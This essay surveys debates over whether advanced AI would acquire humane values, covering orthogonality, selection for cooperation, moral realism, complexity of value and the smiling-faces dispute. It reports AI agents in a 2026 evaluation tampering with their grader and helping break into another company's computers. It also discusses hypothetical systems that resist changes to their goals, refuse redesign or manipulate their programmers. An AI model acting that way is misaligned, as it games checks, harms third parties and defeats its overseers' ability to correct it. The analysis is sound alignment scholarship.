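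In the game, systems therefore have a reason to be fair to others who can hurt them or whose help is worth more than their property. Carlsmith likewise says the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He still thinks these benefits could matter, because there may be important stages on the way to very powerful AI when neither humans nor AI systems can overrule the other. An AI might have good reason to join a fair arrangement during those stages.

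Carlsmith's idea of niceness goes further than this. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If it woke up in a civilization of weak and slow aliens, it wouldn't kill them just because it could get away with it. Humans seem to have acquired some of this niceness from a long history of cooperation, so perhaps AI systems could too. An ally who stays loyal when loyalty is costly is more valuable than one who is always calculating their own advantage, and selection can favor real concern for others if those others can see it and respond to it. But this selection would take time, and a self-improving system might outgrow its partners long before cooperation led it to care about them.

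Experimental evidence on whether selection makes AI agents cooperate is limited. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations, with the top half surviving each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. These are old models, and the changes may have come from the way agents wrote new strategies rather than from selection. Still, the different results from much the same contest suggest that the starting model matters a lot.

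Humans could try to reward AI systems for helping them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when natural selection would favor such help. In their model, each copy of an AI either helps humans or works only on its own replication. A copy that helps gives up a share c of the resources it would otherwise use to replicate. Because copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, a failure can strike all of them at once, which happens with probability p in each generation. Humans can then restore the copies that helped them, so helping works as insurance against these failures.

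If humans always restore the right copies and the AI can't restore itself, selection favors a lineage in which a fraction p/c of the copies help. With p = 2% and c = 10%, that is 20%. The fraction falls quickly if humans make mistakes or the AI learns to repair itself:

| How often humans judge correctly | AI's repair capacity as a share of humans' | Copies that help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
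| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Humans can do better by also rewarding helpful copies when nothing has gone wrong. If they correctly tell helpful copies from selfish ones 90% of the time, a helpful copy is 80 percentage points more likely to get the reward than a selfish one. A reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal output then makes up for the 10% it loses by helping, and selection favors lineages in which every copy helps.

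This result is hopeful, but Lo and Zhao doubt that the conditions will last. AI systems may become better at maintaining themselves. Judging them takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favor some help to humans, but less than humans need to survive. The model describes only what the copies do, so a lineage could help humans for thousands of generations without caring about them.

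Fairness would also cover only part of what humans value. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who like paperclips, obey every law, keep every agreement, and gradually come to own most of the universe. Everyone else lives safely on an estate that is enormous by today's standards. He thinks this is very different from killing everyone and taking their property, but that turning almost all reachable resources into paperclips would still be a catastrophic waste.

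### Heylighen's case against separating intelligence and values

Heylighen accepts that natural selection produces selfish and domineering creatures, but denies that today's AI systems resemble them. In his account, values begin with self-maintenance. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A thirsty animal looks for water, unlike a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry.

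A language model is more like the river. If the power fails, it stops until the data center's staff restart it. It produces answers for other people and gets its goals from them. Users have favored useful systems, so Heylighen expects AI to be submissive and too eager to please. He sees no reason for it to want power, and he thinks it can't suffer because it has no body or life of its own to protect.

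He also rejects the orthogonality thesis, at least for language models, because he thinks intelligence can't work without values. He bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts and possibilities deserve attention. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games. If each word of a 500-word answer can be any of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible answers, more than any computer could check.

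Animals avoid this problem because their senses and feelings direct them to what matters for survival. Heylighen argues that language models avoid it by continuing a text in ways that are plausible given what humans have written, and that human writing carries human values as well as knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory may suggest new alloys, but it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

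An AI that cared only about paperclips would lack these filters. If it tried to remove every obstacle, it would have to deal with hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but introduce rust. Heylighen thinks the AI would be overwhelmed by possibilities long before it threatened anyone. He also expects little from self-improvement alone, because a system learns nothing new about the outside world by rewriting its own code.

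He is right that a capable system needs shortcuts, but they don't have to be humane. Chess programs beat the best human players without looking at 4 × 10^88 games, partly because they have learned which positions are promising. A program trained on losing chess, in which players try to get rid of their pieces, would learn different shortcuts and narrow its search in the same way. A paperclip maximizer would need to notice ore deposits, electricity prices and anyone likely to switch it off, but could ignore poetry. It wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles, just as generals don't need one to win a war.

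Heylighen's own account of evolution supports the same conclusion. The selectors in a tapeworm narrow its options very well, but its values are not human. His argument is convincing against a perfect maximizer that considers every possibility, but a system can pursue a single goal effectively without being perfect.

He could reply that the real world is much messier than chess, so good shortcuts are hard to find, and human writing is by far the richest source of them. This seems right, so learned shortcuts probably don't serve every goal equally well at first. Knowing how bridges fall down helps with almost any goal, but a sense of what counts as a reasonable solution comes from people, and a system with a very strange goal would have to unlearn or override parts of it. That would make some combinations of intelligence and goals harder to build than others, but not impossible. A self-improving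 system could also learn new shortcuts by trial and error, as chess programs do.

The filters in current systems also let through more than Heylighen's factory example suggests. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the people whose writing trained those agents would presumably not have suggested this. The episode doesn't prove that the agents had a drive for power, but hundreds of them evidently found a harmful step plausible enough to take.

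Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can reproduce on their own. If selection favored the agents that made the most copies of themselves, they could evolve values that conflict with human ones and start competing with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the ability to replicate, which a self-improving system would need to build and run its own successors.

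## Whether greater intelligence leads to better values

A system with no rivals and no partners might still acquire good values by working out what is right. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would find them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. What they require resembles what humans value.

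The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. At 60% each, it is about 13%.

### Whether a machine would find moral truths

Most people think of cruelty as a mistake rather than a matter of taste. They would say that someone who tortures animals for fun is making a mistake even if everyone around him approves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, yet Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. If a goal can be irrational in itself, an AI's goal of turning people into paperclips might be irrational too.

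History offers only weak evidence for moral truths, though the abolition of slavery looks a lot like a discovery. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives other explanations for the spread of liberal values. Those values may suit industrial economies, or the countries that held them may have happened to win the important wars. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. And since we judge the past by present values, almost any history would look like progress to the people living at the end of it. None of this shows that there are no moral truths.

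If moral truths exist, a superintelligent system seems well placed to find them. Bostrom has compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. But ethics has no obvious equivalent of the failed predictions that eventually expose a wrong theory in physics, so a more intelligent system might just get better at defending the assumptions it started with.

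In the past, people who suffered from a wrong often corrected it themselves, by protesting and striking. Forethought points out that this won't always work. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, for example, and chickens can't organize protests. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain about how people treat them. An AI system would have to recognize such wrongs without hearing from the victims, and it is unclear how much intelligence helps with that.

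### Whether knowing what is right would change what it does

Philosophers called internalists think that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation with it. If a man told us that stealing was wrong but showed no reluctance to steal, we might doubt that he meant it. Kant went further and held that more rational beings would see more clearly what is moral and be more inclined to do it. Hume thought that a belief moves nobody to act without a desire. Externalists think that people can make moral judgments without any motivation to follow them, and can point to people who believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

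Even if the internalists are right, the motivation might be too weak to matter. A slight reluctance to kill wouldn't stop a system that wanted paperclips badly enough. Forethought also suggests that people might prefer not to learn a moral truth if they expect it to make them act against their own interests. Similarly, a self-improving paperclip maximizer could avoid moral philosophy if it expected the subject to change its goal, just as it would refuse any other change to that goal. But it might learn the moral truth before it recognized this risk, so the argument could still succeed if internalism is true.

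### Whether moral truth would suit humans

Our considered moral judgments are most of the evidence we have about moral truth. A theory on which friendship and joy were worthless would have very little evidence in its favor, so there is some reason to expect the true theory to resemble what humans value.

The resemblance might disappear under strong optimization, though. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter agree today that curing diseases is good. But Forethought expects a life optimized for pleasure alone to become something like undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. If the pleasure theory were true, a system that acted on it might create a future with none of the variety that humans would want.

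Forethought argues that if there are moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird and even alien. Müller and Cannon (2021) say in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that some arguments favor the view that human extinction is ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

The premises are also in tension with one another. If moral truths don't depend on what humans want, a mind unlike ours has a better chance of finding them, but we have less reason to expect that we'll like them. If right and wrong instead depend on what each agent would want after reflection, each agent will probably like its own answer, but different agents will probably reach different answers.

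| View of ethics | Would different minds agree? | Would they act on it? | Would humans like the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truths independent of anyone's wishes, which motivate whoever believes them | more likely | to some extent, unless they avoid learning them | perhaps not |
| Truths independent of anyone's wishes, which motivate only those who already want to do right | more likely | only some of them | perhaps not |
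| What is right for an agent is what it would want on reflection | unlikely | more likely | each person would like their own answer |

### Bostrom's case for orthogonality

Bostrom's view is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, and this skill can serve almost any end. He allows a few weak exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of becoming less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

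The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that knowledge alone cannot create a motive. Bostrom gives three ways it could still be true if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires.

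Nick Bostrom argues that greater intelligence might not lead to better values even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them. An agent could lack whatever faculty that understanding requires and still plan extremely well. Similarly, Derek Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational about Tuesdays, but he could still be very good at arranging his life so that all his pain falls on them.

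This defense depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is only planning skill, it isn't surprising that an intelligent system can have any goal. But that definition doesn't settle whether systems that become very good at planning will also tend to have the moral faculty.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* avoids moral realism and asks what someone who rejects orthogonality has to believe. If no highly capable system can have the goal of making paperclips, then no pattern of training or course of evolution could produce a system with that goal. A human society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one would have to fail, even if some powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless they succeeded and promised never to switch the system on. Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong, but people do make claims of this kind.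 The philosopher Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or contradict itself.

Armstrong's argument is convincing within its limits. He excludes goals that refer to the system's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the system to use. He doesn't claim a proof for systems that humans could build, and instead defends the weaker thesis that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals. He thinks this thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't supply good goals for them.

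### Possible goals and likely goals

Orthogonality means that a capable system could have any goal, but it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Suppose ten out of a million possible goals would be good for humans. A system that drew its goal at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a good one. If developers aimed for the good goals and succeeded half the time, the chance would be 1 in 2. Orthogonality is true in both cases.

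The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes this objection in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He complains about the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. Thermodynamics, he says, allows in principle for your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that. He wants to know which goals will go with which kinds of intelligence in practice. The systems people build will start from human designs and human teaching, then change through contact with the world, so he thinks we can learn little about them from the fact that a random mind wouldn't care about us. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that people replace the claim about what is possible with a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of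 hostile AI.

Goertzel is right that the orthogonality thesis contains no probabilities. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being easy to build, but his point is the opposite of Goertzel's: it might be hard to give a system a goal that respects humans. Neither of them can work out how likely a combination is from orthogonality alone. Goertzel relies instead on teaching and design, as Heylighen does when he argues that capable systems need shortcuts from human writing. If they are right, AI systems may well end up with humane goals, but much more because of what people taught them and how people designed them than because of intelligence itself.

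Goertzel thinks something like a universal attractor may exist. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he says his intuition is that nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on values such as "Joy, Growth and Choice". But he adds that these values are very abstract and probably compatible with many specific value systems that people today would find abhorrent.

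### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for AI risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control, the word means *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. In the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined into one argument.

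Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an adult playing chess against a small child. The adult can step back from the game, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A system that only searched for good moves would never do this, but it would also never seize the power supply, because that isn't a chess move. To become dangerous, it has to consider actions outside the game, and Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't then examine its own goal too.

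Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. They don't expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first two thoughts but not the third.

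Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could have all of these thoughts but would reject some of them as false by its standards. A more intelligent system can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that the idea is true. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. Häggström admits that this assumes "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goal, so he leaves some issues about moral realism unsettled.

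The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its original goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not simply to make paperclips.

This answer makes it true almost by definition that moral insight doesn't change a final goal. The drawback is that we could watch a system make paperclips for years without knowing whether paperclips were its final goal. Whether real systems have goals as fixed as the ones Häggström describes is a separate question, and Müller and Cannon are right that humans often don't. But when people revise a goal, they usually do it because of something else they care about. The adult, for example, lets the child win because she cares about the child. A system whose other concerns were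 all about Go could reflect indefinitely without finding a reason to lose on purpose.

So Müller and Cannon's objection may weaken the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, but it gives us little reason to expect good values, and they don't claim otherwise. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Petersen's argument from complicated goals

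In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) accepts much of what Bostrom says and tries to derive ethics from it. He begins by observing that even "maximize paperclips" is a vague instruction. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip that nobody could ever use because the system has already turned all the paper and all the people into clips. Nobody could program in every answer, so the system would have to learn what its own goal is.

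Petersen describes an old difficulty with learning a final goal, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If a system changes its goal because the goal fails by some further standard, that standard was its real goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet Dickens's Scrooge seems to learn that warmth and company are worth more than money. Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard, meaning how well all of a system's beliefs and aims fit together. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

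Coherence also has to hold over time, so a coherent agent needs its future selves to cooperate. Petersen borrows an example from Sharon Street in which a woman called Hortense has Parfit's Tuesday preference. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

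Software can copy itself, split and merge, so the idea of its "future self" is blurry. Petersen thinks a system would see no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant that carries on its goals. It would also see its designers as earlier links in the same chain. A system designed to make paperclips would therefore make useful ones, because its designers wanted them to hold paper together. Even if the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, her goals would be connected to other people's. The system would end up looking for the most coherent way to fit everyone's goals together, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

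Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical, with an exception for any whose goals are simple enough to program directly. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), he calls the comfort his earlier argument offered "pretty cold".

The early steps of Petersen's argument seem right, but coherence can't establish everything he uses it to establish. He discusses Bostrom's proposal that a system unsure of its goal should average the possible goals, weighted by their probability. Suppose it is 60% sure that only useful paperclips count and 40% sure that all paperclips do. It can make 100 useful clips and leave everyone alone, or turn everything on Earth into 1,000 useless ones. The second option has the higher weighted average, 400 to 100.

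| How the system scores each goal | 100 useful clips | 1,000 useless clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one point per clip that counts | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 |
| best outcome under each goal scores 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

Both ways of scoring are coherent, but the Earth survives under only one of them. Coherence alone doesn't require kindness, as Petersen accepts. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that being a consistent agent is enough to make someone ethical, and Allan Gibbard replied that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could set out to maximize suffering.

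The step from future selves to designers is weaker still. Goal preservation gives a system a reason to care about its successors' goals, but not to serve its predecessors, unless it already believes it should do what they meant. A blurry boundary between the system and its designers doesn't supply that reason, since people treat day and night differently even though no sharp line separates them. Petersen's argument works much better for a system designed to treat its goal as an open question about what its makers wanted. Such a system is close to Christiano's corrigible assistant and already starts inside the basin of attraction.

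### Whether humans would agree after reflection

It makes sense to ask whether reasoning would lead all humans to the same values before expecting it to lead machines to human values. Forethought doubts that most people, even with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time, would both converge on an accurate view of what is good and be moved to pursue it.

The fact that people agree on some values now isn't much evidence that they would still agree after much more moral reflection, because they have barely started reflecting. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

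More reflection brings people's values closer together only if something pulls them all towards the same place. A random walk illustrates this. If two people start at the same point and take one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 140 metres apart after 10,000. But if something pulls each of them a tenth of the way back to the starting point before every step, they will stay about 3 metres apart, however long they walk.

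There are several candidates for what might pull them:

- *Facts* can settle disagreements about means, but they help much less when people want different things.
- *Consistency* rules out some sets of values but leaves a great many.
- *Shared human feelings* could keep people fairly close together, but they would have no such effect on a mind that never had them.
- *Moral truths* could pull every mind the same way, if every mind could detect them.

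Forethought doubts that shared feelings are enough to make even humans agree on values. Two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters could still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They could also disagree about how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from them.

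People might agree on what is right and still not act on it. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers. More wealth may not change this much. Forethought estimates that billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without shrinking their fortunes, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that.

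This test is demanding, however, because it requires people to agree closely enough to get most of the value the future could hold, and Forethought thinks small differences could lose most of it. Two people could fail the test and both still value friendship, knowledge and fun. The essay gives good reason to doubt that reflection would lead all humans to the same values, but it is weaker evidence that reflection would take them outside the range of human values altogether. People who redesigned their own minds might end up outside that range, since they could also edit the feelings that keep their values close together.

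Forethought suggests that readers who find the idea of moral truth confusing can instead ask which minds would converge on the same values. If humans, aliens and AI systems all would, the basin of attraction is enormous. If only humans would, an AI has to start out fairly human for reflection to help. Of the four candidates, only moral truths could make the basin enormous, and only if the argument's second and third premises were also true.

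Goertzel thinks we shouldn't ask for values to stay the same. In his IEET essay, he notes that human values have changed a great deal since the Stone Age, and he expects that people who carefully upgraded their own brains would end up with values that seem bizarre to us. He compares them with an AI that starts with human values, sees no fundamental difference between a mind in a computer and a mind in a brain, and improves itself just as carefully. He suspects that the range of minds it might become would closely resemble the range humans might become.

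He allows that small initial differences could grow very large, but expects the humans to diverge as much as the AI. Even if he is right, the outcomes could differ greatly. If a billion people changed in a billion ways, the future would contain many kinds of minds, and some would probably still care about what we care about. A single AI that took control would change in only one of those ways, and everyone else would have to live with the result.

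## Why human values are hard to specify

If self-improvement alone doesn't lead to human values, designers have to give a system those values, or at least point it towards them, before it starts improving itself. That would be easy if a short formula could capture what humans value. Designers could write the formula, check it by reading it, and let the system copy it into each successor. The complexity of value thesis is the claim that no such formula exists.

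### What "complex" means

The measure here is again Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A million zeros fill a thick book, but one line of Python prints them. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program produces them too. For human values, the program would have to produce a goal that ranks possible futures the way humans would if they thought it over.

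The claim that human values are hard to specify goes further than orthogonality. Even if paperclip maximizers are possible, good AI systems could still be easy to make if a good goal took hardly more code than a goal of making diamonds. *Complexity of value* denies that so little extra code would be enough, and uses William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake to explain why. The list has 18 entries and fewer than 100 words, so it fits easily on a page, but readers understand it only because they already know what things like friendship are. A page of Python holds perhaps 3,000 characters, which leaves about 170 to define each entry for a machine without that knowledge.

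It is hard to explain to an AI what kind of happiness is worth having, even though happiness might look like one of the easier values to specify. The AI might first suggest filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some corrections, it might suggest a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more corrections, a human in a perfect simulation. If someone then explained that people want their friends to be real, the AI might ask what makes a friendship good. Each explanation adds information that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

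Some human values might be means to others, which would shorten the list of values to specify. For example, freedom often makes people happier, so a system designed to maximize only happiness may not need a separate rule about freedom as long as it can make only small changes. But a system that could do anything would score higher by setting people's brains permanently to maximum happiness than by leaving them free.

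Philosophers have proposed much shorter formulas. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test several of them by imagining a genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated and forever.

| Instruction | What the genie might do |
| --- | --- |
| Maximize pleasure | fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating one pleasant experience |
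| Minimize human suffering | kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground |

They admit they can't show that every theory would go wrong. The table records failures so far, and someone could still find a short formula that works.

A counting argument also weighs against a short formula for human values. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but only 2^990 programs of 990 bits, so at most one string in 1,024 has a program that short. If a full account of human values is like a typical long string, nobody will compress it to a sentence. But the digits of pi look random even though a short program generates them, so the counting argument is a reason to start by doubting that such a formula exists, not proof that it doesn't.

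The genome limits how complex the genetic part of human values can be. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so each takes 2 bits and the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Whatever DNA contributes to human wants has to fit into that, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. The limit doesn't cover the values people get from their parents, friends, languages and religions. It is also only an upper limit. At 3,000 characters a page, 750 megabytes would fill 250,000 pages, so the genetic part could be far shorter than that and still much longer than the single page.

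Taken strictly, the thesis could be false because Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program but not how long it runs. A short program might, in principle, simulate the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species, discard all but one that resembles humans, and copy its values. *Complexity of value* rules this out because it would take an absurd amount of computing and do terrible things to the discarded species. It also sets aside "meta" solutions, in which a system works out its goal by studying people. The remaining claim is that designers who want to write down a final goal and then leave it alone can't keep it short and get a good result.

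If a goal takes 100 bits to describe, a system that picked its goal by tossing coins would have about one chance in 10^30 of picking it. Human values presumably take far more than 100 bits. AI systems don't choose goals by tossing coins, but for self-improvement to lead to human values, the information that describes those values has to come from somewhere. It could come from people, from what they wrote, or from a history similar enough to ours to produce the same values.

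Beliefs are different from values. Our ancestors evolved abilities for finding fruit trees, avoiding snakes and working out who was plotting against them, and those same abilities later let people discover general relativity. *Complexity of value* explains this by saying that good reasoning has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple explanations that fit the evidence", which works on every kind of problem. If values have no such core, a system that learns to do the right thing in a thousand ordinary cases may have learned nothing about the next unusual one, even as it keeps getting better at physics.

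### The smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to avoid writing human values as a formula. As Yudkowsky quotes him in *Magical Categories*, simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values", so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

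Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. A network trained on photographs gives every image a score, including images unlike any it was trained on. While the AI is weak, the easiest way to raise the score is to make people smile. Once it can rearrange matter, it can look for whatever scores highest per atom. If a drawing of a smile takes 10,000 atoms, the atoms in one adult are enough for more than 10^23 drawings. Even if the network gave each drawing only a millionth of the score of a real smile, the drawings' total score would be far higher than that of the adult's smile.

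Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that is better than humans at recognition, and that no human mistakes a molecule for a happy person. He objected that Yudkowsky's scenario required a machine able to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network.

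Hibbard was right that drawings and faces are easy to tell apart, but a network that can tell them apart may not treat the difference as important. It can detect that a drawing is smaller and flatter than a face and still classify both as smiles, as people do when they call the drawing a smiley. Yudkowsky later argued that even a million training photographs might not be enough if none of them showed a molecular smile, because the data would not determine whether it counted as a smile.

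Better recognition also solves only part of the problem. If the network accepted only real human faces, the AI would make as many smiling faces as it had material for, whether or not anyone behind them was enjoying anything. If it recognized happiness itself, it might find that happy humans take the fewest resources when they sit quietly in jars. The system would then make no recognition errors and still produce a world that almost nobody wants, because happiness is only one of the things humans value.

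By the time of the dispute, Hibbard had moved on from hard-wired recognition. As Yudkowsky read it, Hibbard's 2004 paper proposed using people's agreement or disagreement to teach the system what happiness was. This plan is better because people could object to the jars, but the system has to give weight to their objections.

### Knowing what people meant

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard. The nanny is an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, whether they like it or not. We would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore finds it strange to call a machine superintelligent if it has the same idea.

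Loosemore thinks the nanny is dangerous only if it treats its own conclusions as infallible. A capable system would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it always stops searching before it has considered everything. If its programmers told it that the drip resulted from a design error, it should take this as seriously as any other sign of a mistake. Loosemore expects a system that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints, including a check with its programmers, would shape each decision. He therefore claims that even a badly designed AI would make itself safe, which would give self-improvement something very like a basin of attraction around human intentions.

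I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would certainly spot its own errors, but it needs a standard to judge what counts as an error. If the nanny AI's goal is to bring every human brain as close as possible to a certain chemical state, the programmers' protest is good evidence that they wrote the wrong goal, but not that the dopamine drip will fail to produce that state. The nanny can therefore doubt all its beliefs and still have no reason to cancel the drip. It would also refuse Loosemore's redesign, for the reasons Omohundro gave.

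Humans often know what others want without wanting it themselves. The better a con artist understands his victim's hopes, the better he can exploit them. Critics cite Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as a failed prediction that machines would never understand human values. In a preface he added later, Yudkowsky calls that reading obviously false. His point was about how much an AI's goals have to include, which is separate from what the AI can predict.

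Loosemore's stronger point is about the check itself. Yudkowsky had called it an extremely good idea for a system to compare its code with what the programmers intended, but warned that a system trying to maximize their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that must consult its programmers before acting would operate on them first. The question is fair, since a system with a firm rule to ask first wouldn't do this. But the rule also has to specify that the programmers answer as they are now, that the system may not wear them down or mislead them, and which actions are big enough to need approval. Those details are much shorter than a full account of human values, so the check does make the task easier. But people still have to get those details right, because the system won't do it for them.

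He also points out that nobody has built a general intelligence that runs on explicit logic and a single goal, whereas there were about seven billion people, whose minds balance many weak constraints. This is a good reason to doubt that future AI systems will be as literal as the genie, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind. People have a great deal in common besides the way they make decisions, and a mind could balance many weak constraints that all concerned making paperclips.

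Designers who tell an AI to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them still have a specification problem, because the early version has to store this instruction in some form before it understands the phrase "human values". If what it stores is "whatever my programmers praise", the later version will understand what the programmers meant but will still pursue praise, since its understanding comes too late to help them write the instruction.

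### Whether people know what they value

Designers would have trouble describing human values even if they had unlimited space, because people are bad at reporting what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm collect evidence for this from psychology. In one study, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed each man his chosen photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Few men noticed the switch, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some said they liked her smile, although the woman they had originally chosen looked solemn.

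Patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate do something similar. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up from his chair. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. That answer came from his left hemisphere, which controls speech and hadn't received the word.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgments. Small studies like these often fail when other researchers repeat them, so they deserve less weight than the photographs.

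They draw evidence from neuroeconomics, which studies how brains make choices. Some neurons in primates fire at rates that track how valuable an action seems. A designer would have trouble copying a utility function from these rates because they are noisy and reflect at least two processes, one that repeats whatever worked before and another that predicts results and plans for them. The brain also measures value against a moving reference point, so the same mug can be worth more to someone once they own it.

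All this makes it hard to write human values down by asking people or scanning their brains, but it is much less clear that the values are complex as a result. Someone could have a very simple preference and be unable to explain it well, and this may have been true of the man with the photograph. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves see some hope, because the planning process may contain something like a consistent set of values that habit and impulse obscure. If so, researchers might be able to extract it.

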